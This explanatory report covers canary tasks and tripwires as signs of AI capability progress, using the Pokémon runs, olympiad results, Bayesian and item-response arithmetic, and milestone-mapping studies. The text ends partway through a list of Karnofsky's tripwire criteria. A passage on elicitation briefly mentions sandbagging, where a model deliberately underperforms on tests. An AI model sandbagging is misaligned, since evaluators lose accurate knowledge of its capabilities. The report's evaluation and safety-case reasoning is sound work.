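# Canary and tripwire tasks as indicators of AI capability progress

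## What is a canary task, and what is it for?

A canary task is a fixed, easily checked task that current AI models fail. Forecasters treat the first success by a model as a sign of wider progress. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners once carried underground to warn them of bad air. Such tasks appeal to people who follow AI because general progress is hard to observe. A company can announce that its new model is more capable, but outsiders want something specific to look for, chosen in advance.

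Finishing a Pokémon game is one example. Pokémon Red is a children's role-playing game from the 1990s in which the player works through towns, caves and puzzles. In early 2025, Anthropic began streaming attempts at the game by its Claude models, which kept failing. *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, defined success for any large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). The model had to collect every gym badge and beat the game's last opponents, without anyone helping it past a particular spot where it was stuck.

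Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, had written that an AI would probably (about 80%) play such a game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The success was therefore no great surprise to her, though it came early. That August, she scored all her task forecasts in the newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she doubted that she should mechanically raise her probabilities for far larger events, such as the full automation of AI research. She had picked the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

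*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an equally modest reading, in which small improvements added up until the model could get past the last obstacle. According to the post, the previous model, Opus 4.6, had reached the last big cave, Victory Road, but stayed there for months because it could not find the floor switches that the player must push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 had better vision and found them. One commenter argued instead that Opus 4.6 could see the switch but kept dismissing it as decoration, which is a failure of reasoning rather than vision. Opus 4.7's success alone does not show which explanation is right.

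### The parts of a test

The pass criterion is the rule for what counts as success, including how many attempts a model gets. The harness is the software around the model, which provides its prompts, tools and memory and limits its time or spending. For example, a language model cannot press buttons on a Game Boy, so somebody has to write a program that shows it the screen and carries out its choices. That program can do a little or a lot of the work of playing the game.

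The amount of help a harness gives can shift the date of a "first success" by most of a year. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a sister version of the game, in May 2025, with a stronger harness than Claude's. Early Gemini harnesses had aids such as a minimap and helper agents for the boulder puzzles. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a Gemini model first won with a harness comparable to Claude's around March 2026. The Manifold question *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025* accepted Gemini's win despite the extra help. Other observers wanted a stricter test. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, for instance, preferred Claude's attempts as a measure of underlying progress because Claude's harness gave less help.

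Even that harness kept changing. For Opus 4.7, its developer, David Hershey of Anthropic, added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and let the model queue more button presses in one step. He also removed some earlier aids. Nobody appears to have run the older models in the new version, so we can only guess how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness (though Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming). Step counts also depend on the harness, because a developer can lower them by allowing more presses per step. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reported that GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

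A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students, can serve as a small benchmark. In 2025 AI models scored high enough for a gold medal, but all of them failed problem 6. Cotra made one of her forecasts about the hardest problem of the 2026 contest, which turned that single item into a canary task. In July 2026 several AI systems scored 42 out of 42. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them.

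Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Pokémon Red is somewhat contaminated, since the internet is full of walkthroughs and both Claude and Gemini recalled facts from them while playing. Benchmark makers sometimes put a marker called a "canary string" in their files to help developers keep test data out of training sets. Canary strings are unrelated to canary tasks, despite the similar name.

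### What people use such tasks for

Forecasters use canary tasks to commit in advance to reconsidering their views if something they do not expect happens. *Agreement on AGI canary signals* (2023) presents choosing such a signal as a step towards making one's view of the future falsifiable. The commitment is useful because people are good at explaining away surprises afterwards.

Continued failure should also change a forecast. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game* (2025) opened in March 2025. When five forecasters had answered, their median was 13 July 2025. When eight had answered, the estimate was later than the end of December, and Claude did not beat the game until May 2026.

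A company or government may instead want the result to set off a decision. For this it can use a tripwire, which is a capability, or a test result standing for it, that people agree in advance will trigger some action. Tripwires usually take the form of if-then commitments. In an example from *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get such help from it, and must delay the model if necessary.

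Nobody can test that capability directly, so Karnofsky proposes limit evals, the hardest practicable tests of a tripwire capability. A limit eval here might have the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model could pass and still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test differs from real conditions. But no practical way to find out would remain, so Karnofsky argues that developers should assume a strong possibility of the capability and act on it. Otherwise, a developer who reads too little into a pass may release the model before discovering the mistake. A forecaster has no reason to adopt the same rule, because a forecast based on a lucky pass can be corrected later.

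Many tests are spot checks, which use one task or a handful of tasks to give a quick impression of a new model. Hershey told Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he had wanted a way to see how Claude handles very long tasks, and that for this purpose the stream was a success even while Claude was still losing. His colleague Dianne Na Penn similarly told The Information that multiple-choice questions cannot show how well a model pursues a goal over many actions. In a spot check, how a model fails can be more informative than whether it fails. For weeks, viewers watched Opus 4.5 walk past a key card it needed, apparently convinced that objects on the ground were worthless, and a score of "fail" would have hidden this.

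The same task can serve more than one of these purposes. In *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), a staff member at the research organisation Epoch AI spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his own work, trying to get AI agents (models that act through software tools) to do them. The tasks were to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write an article from supplied data, and move a finished article from Google Docs to two publishing platforms. None of the attempts produced something he would use. He then estimated when agents would succeed. He gave the website a 10% chance of success on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. He gave the article a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the turn of 2029. The tasks thus gave him an impression of current agents and a set of forecasts that can be checked against later models.

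### Where the word comes from

Computer scientist Oren Etzioni introduced the canary metaphor to the debate in an early 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes him as a noted sceptic of AI risk. Etzioni wrote that a fundamental new capability would be "the equivalent of a canary collapsing", a warning that superintelligence was near. His candidates were AI that formulates its own learning problems, human-level self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He excluded the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence, so the warning would come too late. He also excluded victories at the board game Go, which he credited to the people who had framed the problem and designed the solution.

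Etzioni wanted his canaries mainly for reassurance. None had collapsed, so he considered talk of catastrophe a distraction, and he thought society would have ample time to prepare once one did. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, which reprints the article with comments, accepts several of the canaries but rejects that inference. If human-level AI is close by the time they collapse, and preparation takes many years, then waiting for the collapse would leave too little time to prepare. The response compares this to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has begun. Etzioni's reassurance depends on how long after a canary's collapse human-level AI would arrive, and he gave no estimate of that.

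Cremer and Whittlestone, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, took up his suggestion the same year in *Canaries in Technology Mines*. They distinguished canaries from general markers of progress by using the word only for signs that a particular transformation may be near, such as human-level AI or the automation of a line of work. They used expert interviews and a causal map to look for milestones on which many others depend. *Artificial Canaries*, a longer 2021 article reprinted as Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), connected such warnings to governance because they would give the public time to debate a technology before its effects arrived. Karnofsky's 2024 tripwires go further by specifying the response along with the warning.

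All these writers had broad capabilities in mind. Cremer and Whittlestone's list of milestones, for example, includes "causal reasoning", which nobody can quickly mark pass or fail. A canary task, as this report uses the term, is narrower. It gives a clear result, but only by using performance on one small task as a proxy for a large ability.

### How a model is tested

A language model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, because the software usually picks each piece of the answer partly at random from those the model rates as likely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the task from the trial, which is one attempt at it, and from the grader, the logic that scores the attempt. Anthropic runs several trials per task because outputs vary. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises developers to track pass rates over batches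 of runs. Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic describes an agent that failed a test as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

The tester also decides how much effort the model may put in. Many models can reason at length before they answer, so a model that fails on a quick setting may pass on a slower, more expensive one. To set a limit, Cotra imagined a budget comparable to what a person would charge for the same work. The result also depends on the model's tools. In Epoch AI's publishing task, Claude in a browser could not copy the article across, while ChatGPT in its Atlas browser copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

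If a model passes a task with probability p on each independent try, it passes at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. It passes all k tries with probability pᵏ, or pass^k. The two are equal for a single try, and the gap between them widens as k grows. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of passing at least once in four tries (1 − 0.2⁴), but only a 41% chance of passing all four (0.8⁴).

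| Chance of passing one try | At least one pass in four tries | Four passes in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 81% |

A celebrated first success nearly always shows only that a model has succeeded at least once. If a hundred people each give a model one try at a famous puzzle, and it has a 1% chance each time, there is a 63% chance that somebody will see it succeed, and that success is the one people share. A single success may be enough to cause concern when the task is finding a flaw in software, because someone can keep trying until an attempt works. An employer needs to know how consistently the model succeeds, because a single failure can do harm. While ChatGPT was mangling those footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

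In practice, repeated attempts are seldom fully independent. A model that does not recognise a switch will fail for the same reason on the tenth attempt as on the first, so retrying helps it little. Long tasks have a different problem, which is that hardly anyone can repeat them. Opus 4.7 won in a single run that lasted months, and it had some luck because none of its Pokémon learned Dig, a move earlier Claudes had used to escape from caves, losing their progress. Viewers disagreed about how much that mattered, and they would need more runs to find out.

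More runs would measure only the model's reliability at Pokémon Red. To draw conclusions about AI in general, a forecaster has to ask how much performance on one task reveals about a model's other abilities, and what testing it on many tasks would add.

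## What does one pass or one failure tell a forecaster?

A pass is evidence that a model has some broad ability only if models without the ability would be less likely to pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

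odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a new model can complete a long project in an unfamiliar setting, and her canary task is to finish a certain video game. She starts with a 20% probability that it can. She thinks a model with the ability would finish the game 90% of the time, and a model without it would still finish 30% of the time. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) works through the same numbers for a patient who may be ill. After a pass, the odds are 1/4 × 90/30 = 3/4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%, so the model still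 probably lacks the ability. After a failure, the odds are 1/4 × 10/70 = 1/28, which is a probability of about 3% and nearly rules the ability out.

Before the test, she should have expected a pass with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. Her probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each result, average to the 20% she started with. A result she strongly expected cannot change her probability much. If she assigns probability E to a pass, seeing one can multiply her probability for any other claim by at most 1/E. Cotra, for example, had put about 80% on her forecast about Pokémon-style games, so learning only that it had come true could raise her probability for any larger claim by at most a quarter, say from 20% to 25%. She could learn more from the early date, because she had thought it less likely.

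### How shortcuts weaken a pass

The 30% in the example covers all the ways a model could get through the game without the ability. The model may have seen a walkthrough in training, the harness may do the difficult parts, or the model may be lucky. The table varies this number and keeps the others fixed.

| Chance of a pass without the ability | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
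|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

As shortcuts become common, a pass loses most of its value as evidence, but a failure keeps most of its value until nearly every model can pass. The value of a failure depends mainly on how often a capable model fails the task, which is 10% of the time in this example.

The pass criterion matters for the same reason. If the forecaster hears only that the model finished at least once in four independent tries, her probability that it has the ability rises only to 25%, because a model without the ability would do that 76% of the time. If she hears that the model finished all four times, her probability rises to 95%. Repeated tries make her less likely to mistake luck for ability, but they do little to rule out contamination, because a memorised walkthrough would help on every try.

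*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect that models will often pass tests of concepts they don't understand. An examiner can check a student's grasp of a concept with a few key questions because people tend to misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, which the questions catch. The paper argues that a model whose misunderstandings are unlike any person's can answer all the key questions correctly and still not understand the concept. In the paper's tests, this happened at high rates even in models with strong benchmark scores.

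Medical researchers can measure both rates by testing people whose condition they already know. Nobody has a collection of AI models known to have or lack a broad ability, so forecasters have to guess the rates for canary tasks. People who agree on the rates will disagree about a result only if they started with different probabilities. But two forecasters who both start at 20% and see the same pass can end at 69% and 27% because they disagree about how common shortcuts are.

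It helps to write the rates down beforehand, so that other people can at least see if they change later. A survey respondent quoted in *Agreement on AGI canary signals* pointed out that protein folding had been a celebrated signal until AI solved large parts of it. Downgrading a signal after AI solves the task is reasonable if the solution uses a shortcut nobody had foreseen.

### When the ability requires the task

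A task can be a prerequisite for an ability. For example, a model that could guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon must be able to answer basic questions about chemistry. A model with the ability is then certain to pass, so the 90% in Bayes' rule becomes 100% and a failure rules the ability out. A pass is often only weak evidence. If 80% of models without the dangerous ability can also answer the questions, a pass raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to 24%.

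Karnofsky uses this logic to spare developers some of the cost of limit evals, the hardest tests that are feasible to run. A team can instead run any cheaper test, provided it can argue that a model must pass that test to pass the limit eval. A poor result is then evidence that the model lacks the tripwire capability. Once models start to pass the cheaper tests, the results are neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger.

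Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the same logic in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. One risk they consider is that AI could help someone without technical skills find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They propose testing models on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. These exercises can adequately stand in for real attacks only if a model that fails them poses no concern. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model should still fail after developers have trained it further on the tasks, and that this training must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has.

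Any step in such an argument can be wrong. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks their model does badly on. They also note that they treat each claim in their template as true, and suggest assigning probabilities instead. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the tasks are real prerequisites, 90% sure that the testers got the best performance out of the model, and 90% sure that the team has thought of the easiest ways to do harm. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73%.

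### Why a capable model might fail

People judge what is a prerequisite for a task from their experience with other people. AI abilities are more jagged, meaning that a model can do hard tasks and fail ones that people find easy. For example, a forecaster who assumed that any competent long-term planner could find a floor switch would have been too quick to conclude from Claude Opus 4.6's failure to finish Pokémon Red that it was a poor long-term planner.

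*STaD* (2026) compared models' scores on reasoning problems with their scores when the prompt supplied some of the intermediate steps. The extra steps helped most on the two harder benchmarks, where unaided models solved between 18% and 46% of the problems. When the experimenters replaced the values in those steps with meaningless text, accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%, so the models needed what the steps contained. A problem counted as solved if any assisted version of it succeeded, which is a generous criterion. Still, the result suggests that many failures come from a missing piece rather than general weakness. A forecaster who sees only that a model failed can't tell whether it lacks one step or all of them.

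Testers may also fail to bring out an ability the model has. Bringing it out, known as elicitation, can involve better prompts, tools and extra training. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studied harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on questions about what characters in a scene believe and want. On average, the eight strongest harnesses corrected 83% of the answers the model got wrong without them, but made 7% of its correct answers wrong. A typical harness would do less well, since these were the best of many. Even these eight struggled with nested beliefs (what one character thinks another believes) when someone was being deceptive.

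A single setting in the harness can hide an ability from every tester who uses it. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness, which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI chose the example and benefits from a high score, but the benchmark's owner later found a large effect too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning. With its reasoning setting switched off, the model still scored 96.7% in the second harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a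 harness, not the model*.

Using the same harness for every model makes them easier to compare, but a failure is then weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. In the video game example, suppose that poor elicitation means a capable model would finish only 50% of the time instead of 90%. A failure would then lower the forecaster's probability from 20% to about 15%, rather than to 3%. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers who face sophisticated attackers to keep trying new prompts, tools and training until they reach diminishing returns. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, though in 2024 they thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of it.

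Failures reported in the academic literature also often come from weaker models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models that researchers tested with the best ones publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not give a testing date, so the study estimated it. Among the 746 papers that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The study did not rerun any tests, so it does not show how many of the reported failures a better model would have avoided.

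### Where a task is most informative

So far, a model has either had the ability or lacked it. Real ability comes in degrees, and exam designers handle this with item response theory. In its common two-parameter form, the chance P of passing an item is:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination. The chance of passing is one half when ability equals difficulty, and the discrimination sets how sharply it rises around that point. The odds of a pass are exp(a(θ − b)), so a given increase in ability always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

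We can use the formula to work out how much a result helps to locate θ. As ability rises, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P). It follows that the logarithm of the chance of a pass changes at the rate a(1 − P), and the logarithm of the chance of a failure at the rate −aP. These rates act like pushes on the estimate of ability. A pass pushes it up, a failure pushes it down, and a surprising result pushes harder. If we square the two pushes and average them, weighting each by its chance, we get the item's information:

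P × a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) × a²P² = a²P(1 − P)

For an item with a discrimination of 2, the numbers are:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a pass | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| −2 | 2% | 0.07 |
| −1 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| +1 | 88% | 0.42 |
| +2 | 98% | 0.07 |
| +3 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

One item that matches the model's ability provides as much information as about a hundred items three units away from it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, saw the same pattern when they fitted the formula to results from 102 language models. In a simulated training run, the most informative questions changed from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end. Choosing questions to suit each model gave more valid and more stable results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, than randomly selecting fifty times as many.

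*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) states that doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information. This is true where ability equals difficulty, but further away, raising the discrimination also changes P. If the item in the table had a discrimination of 4, its information would be 4 at its own difficulty and less than 0.01 two units away. A canary task with very high discrimination is therefore useful only for the short period when models are close to being able to do it.

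When a forecaster picks a canary task, every model fails it. If they are all far below its difficulty, she learns almost nothing from another failure. A pass would change her view a lot under the formula. For the item in the table, a pass is about 200 times as likely from a model at the item's difficulty as from one three units below. But if any model, however weak, has a 5% chance of passing by guessing or using a shortcut, the ratio drops to about 10, and no pass on this item can have a likelihood ratio above 20.

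A task's difficulty and discrimination are also hard to know. A task that every model has failed could be slightly too hard or far too hard. Even when some models pass, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that a question's discrimination in one language had an average correlation of only about 0.10 with its discrimination in another. The paper concludes that discrimination depends on how a question is worded. Imprecise estimates would also lower the correlation, so wording may not be the only reason it is so low.

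The formula also assumes that a single ability, θ, underlies all the results. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted one ability to all six benchmarks than when they fitted a separate ability to each. A canary task may therefore indicate a model's ability at similar tasks fairly well but its general ability much less well.

### Why similar canaries do not count twice

Suppose the model in the video game example finishes a second game, with the same 90% and 30% rates. We can multiply the odds by 3 again only if, once we know whether the model has the ability, knowing the result of one game doesn't help us predict the result of another. Under that assumption, the second pass raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, and five passes would give 98%. Item response theory makes the equivalent assumption, called local independence, which lets testers add up the information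 from separate items.

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are not independent tests, because they are nearly the same game. A model that got through Red with a remembered walkthrough or a helpful harness will probably get through Blue the same way. Suppose a model that has passed Red has a 95% chance of passing Blue if it has the ability and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for the second pass is then 95/80, or about 1.2, and it raises the probability that the model has the ability from 43% to 47%, rather than to the 69% that independence would give. If the second game is an exact copy, the probability stays at 43%.

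Several failures can also share one cause. A model with poor vision may fail five different games because of it, and a forecaster who counts these as five separate pieces of evidence of poor planning will be far too confident. Different models can also fail for the same reason. Models across the leaderboard failed the ARC-AGI-3 game that OpenAI described, but a shared harness may have caused many of those failures, so they may be weaker evidence than they seemed that current AI could not play it. A forecaster learns more from a few canaries with different formats and different possible shortcuts than from many versions of one puzzle.

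### What a run of failures says about the date

Every deadline that passes without a success rules out some possible dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a one-in-four chance each to the first success coming in 2026, in 2027, in 2028 or after 2028. If no model succeeds in 2026, the chance of each remaining option rises to one in three. Her expected date moves later even if she learns nothing about how close the models came.

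A forecaster will find it much harder to infer how close the models came to succeeding. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown but constant chance of success, puts the chance of success on the next try after n failures at 1/(n + 2). If eight models have failed, counting models gives 10%. If the same models made 98 attempts between them, counting attempts gives 1%. The rule doesn't specify which to count, and it assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is wrong when the models are improving.

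Suppose instead that ability grows steadily, so that the odds of a pass increase a hundredfold each year. The date when a model reaches a 50% chance of passing then depends on its chance today, which we can barely estimate from twenty failed attempts.

| Chance of a pass today | Chance that twenty attempts all fail | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 2 |
| 0.0001% | 99.998% | 3 |

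All three rows fit a score of zero, so the score barely helps her choose between one year and three. She knows the growth rate in this example, but in practice she would have to estimate it too. She couldn't do that from two zeros in a row, because the odds might have stayed the same or grown from one in a million to one in ten thousand. If the scores had been 5% one year and 20% the next, she could calculate that the odds had grown almost fivefold, and that at the same rate a model would reach 50% in a little under a year.

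Testers can get a score above zero by breaking the task into smaller steps, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests. If a task has ten steps and a model has an independent 50% chance of completing each one, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per step, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. The total score stays near zero while the steps improve, so a forecaster who watches the steps can predict success earlier. On multiple-choice questions, testers can also record the probability the model gives the right answer, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* does. That probability can rise before the model ever picks that answer.

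Averages over steps can mislead when one step is much harder than the rest. Opus 4.6 would have had a high average in Pokémon Red while it was stuck at the switches. To predict when a model would first succeed, a forecaster would have had to estimate when one would be able to find the switches.

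## How are canaries and tripwires chosen, and what do they set off?

A forecaster who knew that Claude couldn't finish Pokémon Red because it couldn't find the floor switches could have watched only for a model that could find them. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a way to look for such obstacles in AI as a whole. They wanted to find the abilities that many others depend on, because progress on one of those would be an early sign of faster progress elsewhere. Karnofsky instead chose his tripwires by how much harm a capability could do and how hard that harm would be to prevent.

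### From interviews to a map of obstacles

Cremer and Whittlestone's method starts with interviewing experts to identify milestones on the way to some large change, such as human-level AI. Few people are trained to name such milestones, so the interviewer asks about things the experts know well. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human capacities that machines lack. The interviewer then turns each limitation into a milestone, so if an expert says that systems can't keep learning from new data, the milestone is a system that can.

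Next, the experts split into mixed groups and draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from milestone A to milestone B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. Cremer and Whittlestone later added that a group can give the arrows a stricter meaning, for example that B is impossible without A. That makes A a more reliable warning, because B can't arrive first. If A only makes B more likely, researchers may reach B by another route, and anyone watching A will get no warning.

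The organisers then combine the graphs, settle disagreements by discussion and voting, and count the arrows that leave each milestone. Milestones with significantly more outgoing arrows than the rest become the canaries. The method has no rule for what counts as "significantly more", so the experts and organisers have to use their judgement.

In their 2020 trial, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others came from fields such as philosophy, psychology, mathematics and neuroscience. Among other things, they asked what deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, would never be able to do. The answers produced more than thirty milestones, including common sense, grammar, causal reasoning and conscious experience.

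The two researchers then drew the graph themselves, without a workshop. Two milestones had the most outgoing arrows:

- **Symbol-like representations** are abstract, discrete descriptions of what a system perceives, which it can recombine and reuse. The researchers thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning and the formation of concepts all depended on them.
- **Flexible memory** is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it is relevant, and use or revise it. A system that has to wait a long time for the results of its actions, for example, must remember what it did in order to learn from them.

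Cremer and Whittlestone called these results preliminary. An earlier survey had found that experts consider many different relationships between AI milestones plausible, so another pair of researchers might have drawn a very different graph. Cremer and Whittlestone also expected that in a full version of the study, a larger and more varied group would think of more milestones but find it harder to agree on one graph. And they worried that a good map of the obstacles to advanced AI could help people overcome those obstacles.

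Counting arrows can also make a milestone a canary because the experts had several names for what comes after it, and a better choice of experts would not fix this. The researchers kept each interviewee's own terms and acknowledged that several milestones might describe the same problem. For example, flexible memory has one arrow to "continual learning" and another to learning from "dynamic data". If these are the same ability, flexible memory should have one arrow fewer.

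### Can anyone check these milestones?

Cremer and Whittlestone hoped that others would build benchmarks and forecasting questions for their canaries. A task for flexible memory is easy to write. A tester could teach a model the rules of an invented game on Monday, correct one of them on Tuesday, and have it play on Friday. But a model could pass if its harness saved every conversation to a file and searched the file later. This arguably meets the definition of flexible memory, though it is much less clear that saved files would make the other abilities on the graph possible. If they would not, a pass does not warn that those abilities are coming.

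A forecasting researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described the same problem with red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk, the researcher said.

Six years later, it is hard to say whether either canary has collapsed. AI systems now write grammatical prose, and several got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so AI has largely gained at least two abilities that were supposed to depend on symbol-like representations. But test scores can't show whether the systems use such representations internally. This canary would have been difficult to use in any case, because the representations are harder to observe than the abilities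 they were meant to signal.

Flexible memory seems partly achieved, with a lot of help from software. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. This fits the graph, in which memory helps a system cope with complex environments that give little feedback. But the harness stored the reasoning, and a model that remembers its reasoning during a test may still be unable to build up knowledge over months of work. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether this canary has collapsed.

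### What AI researchers would watch for

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked what milestones or evidence would change the researchers' minds, and 22 answered. The table lists some of their proposals and what a tester would still have to decide.

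| Proposed milestone | What a tester would have to decide |
|---|---|
| A model writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct, so that it could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library for building AI | How to check that every line is correct |
| An AI system trains a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) almost unaided | How much help to allow, and how good the new model must be |
| AI proposes a new approach to a late stage of training and shows that it works on a large model | Who judges whether the idea is new |
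| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | How to measure their output with and without AI |
| A model gets better at judging research ideas in fields it was not trained on | How to establish which ideas are good |
| People can no longer understand how a model works | What counts as understanding |

Most of these are work tasks, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone's interviewees named mental faculties. The difference is partly due to the questions, since the earlier interviewers asked what deep learning lacked and the later ones asked what people might observe. Coding came up most often, in eight interviews. Five included what Field and colleagues call existence proofs, which are demonstrations that AI can do something, even if unreliably. These are the closest to canary tasks. The researcher who suggested the 7-billion-parameter model said that success would be meaningful even if the system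 couldn't repeat it reliably, partly because others could understand it so easily.

Some researchers proposed other kinds of indicators. One planned around METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and was waiting for it to reach 40 hours. Another thought AI might be about to improve rapidly if its abilities became more even across tasks, because a model could then improve itself without getting stuck on a weak area. A third would watch whether companies were keeping their most advanced systems for internal use. Keeping systems internal would also make canary tasks less useful to the public, because outsiders can't see when a model they don't know about first succeeds at one. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

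These views come from a small, self-selected group. The interviewers invited 182 people, and some participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. The study is most useful as a source of ideas for canaries, and its counts are weak evidence of how common each idea is among AI researchers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, recommends tracking broad indicators instead of individual feats. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and people directed, checked and revised the work. The review groups the indicators into five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, spending on computing power, and capabilities relevant to national security. Each area relates to a question on which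 forecasters disagree. For instance, the share of AI research done by machines is evidence about whether AI progress will speed itself up.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating these indicators as tripwires. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. But they do recommend setting triggers for reassessment. If AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or did more than half of AI research, they would want planners to revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away. The warning and the recommendation are compatible because this kind of trigger requires planners only to reconsider their assumptions and leaves them free to decide what to do.

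An indicator is useful only if someone keeps it up to date. The review, written in early 2026, describes models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI had reached a very different conclusion about one of its own models.

### Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire

A tripwire has to justify an expensive response, so surprise or scientific interest is not a sufficient reason to choose one. Karnofsky proposes five criteria:

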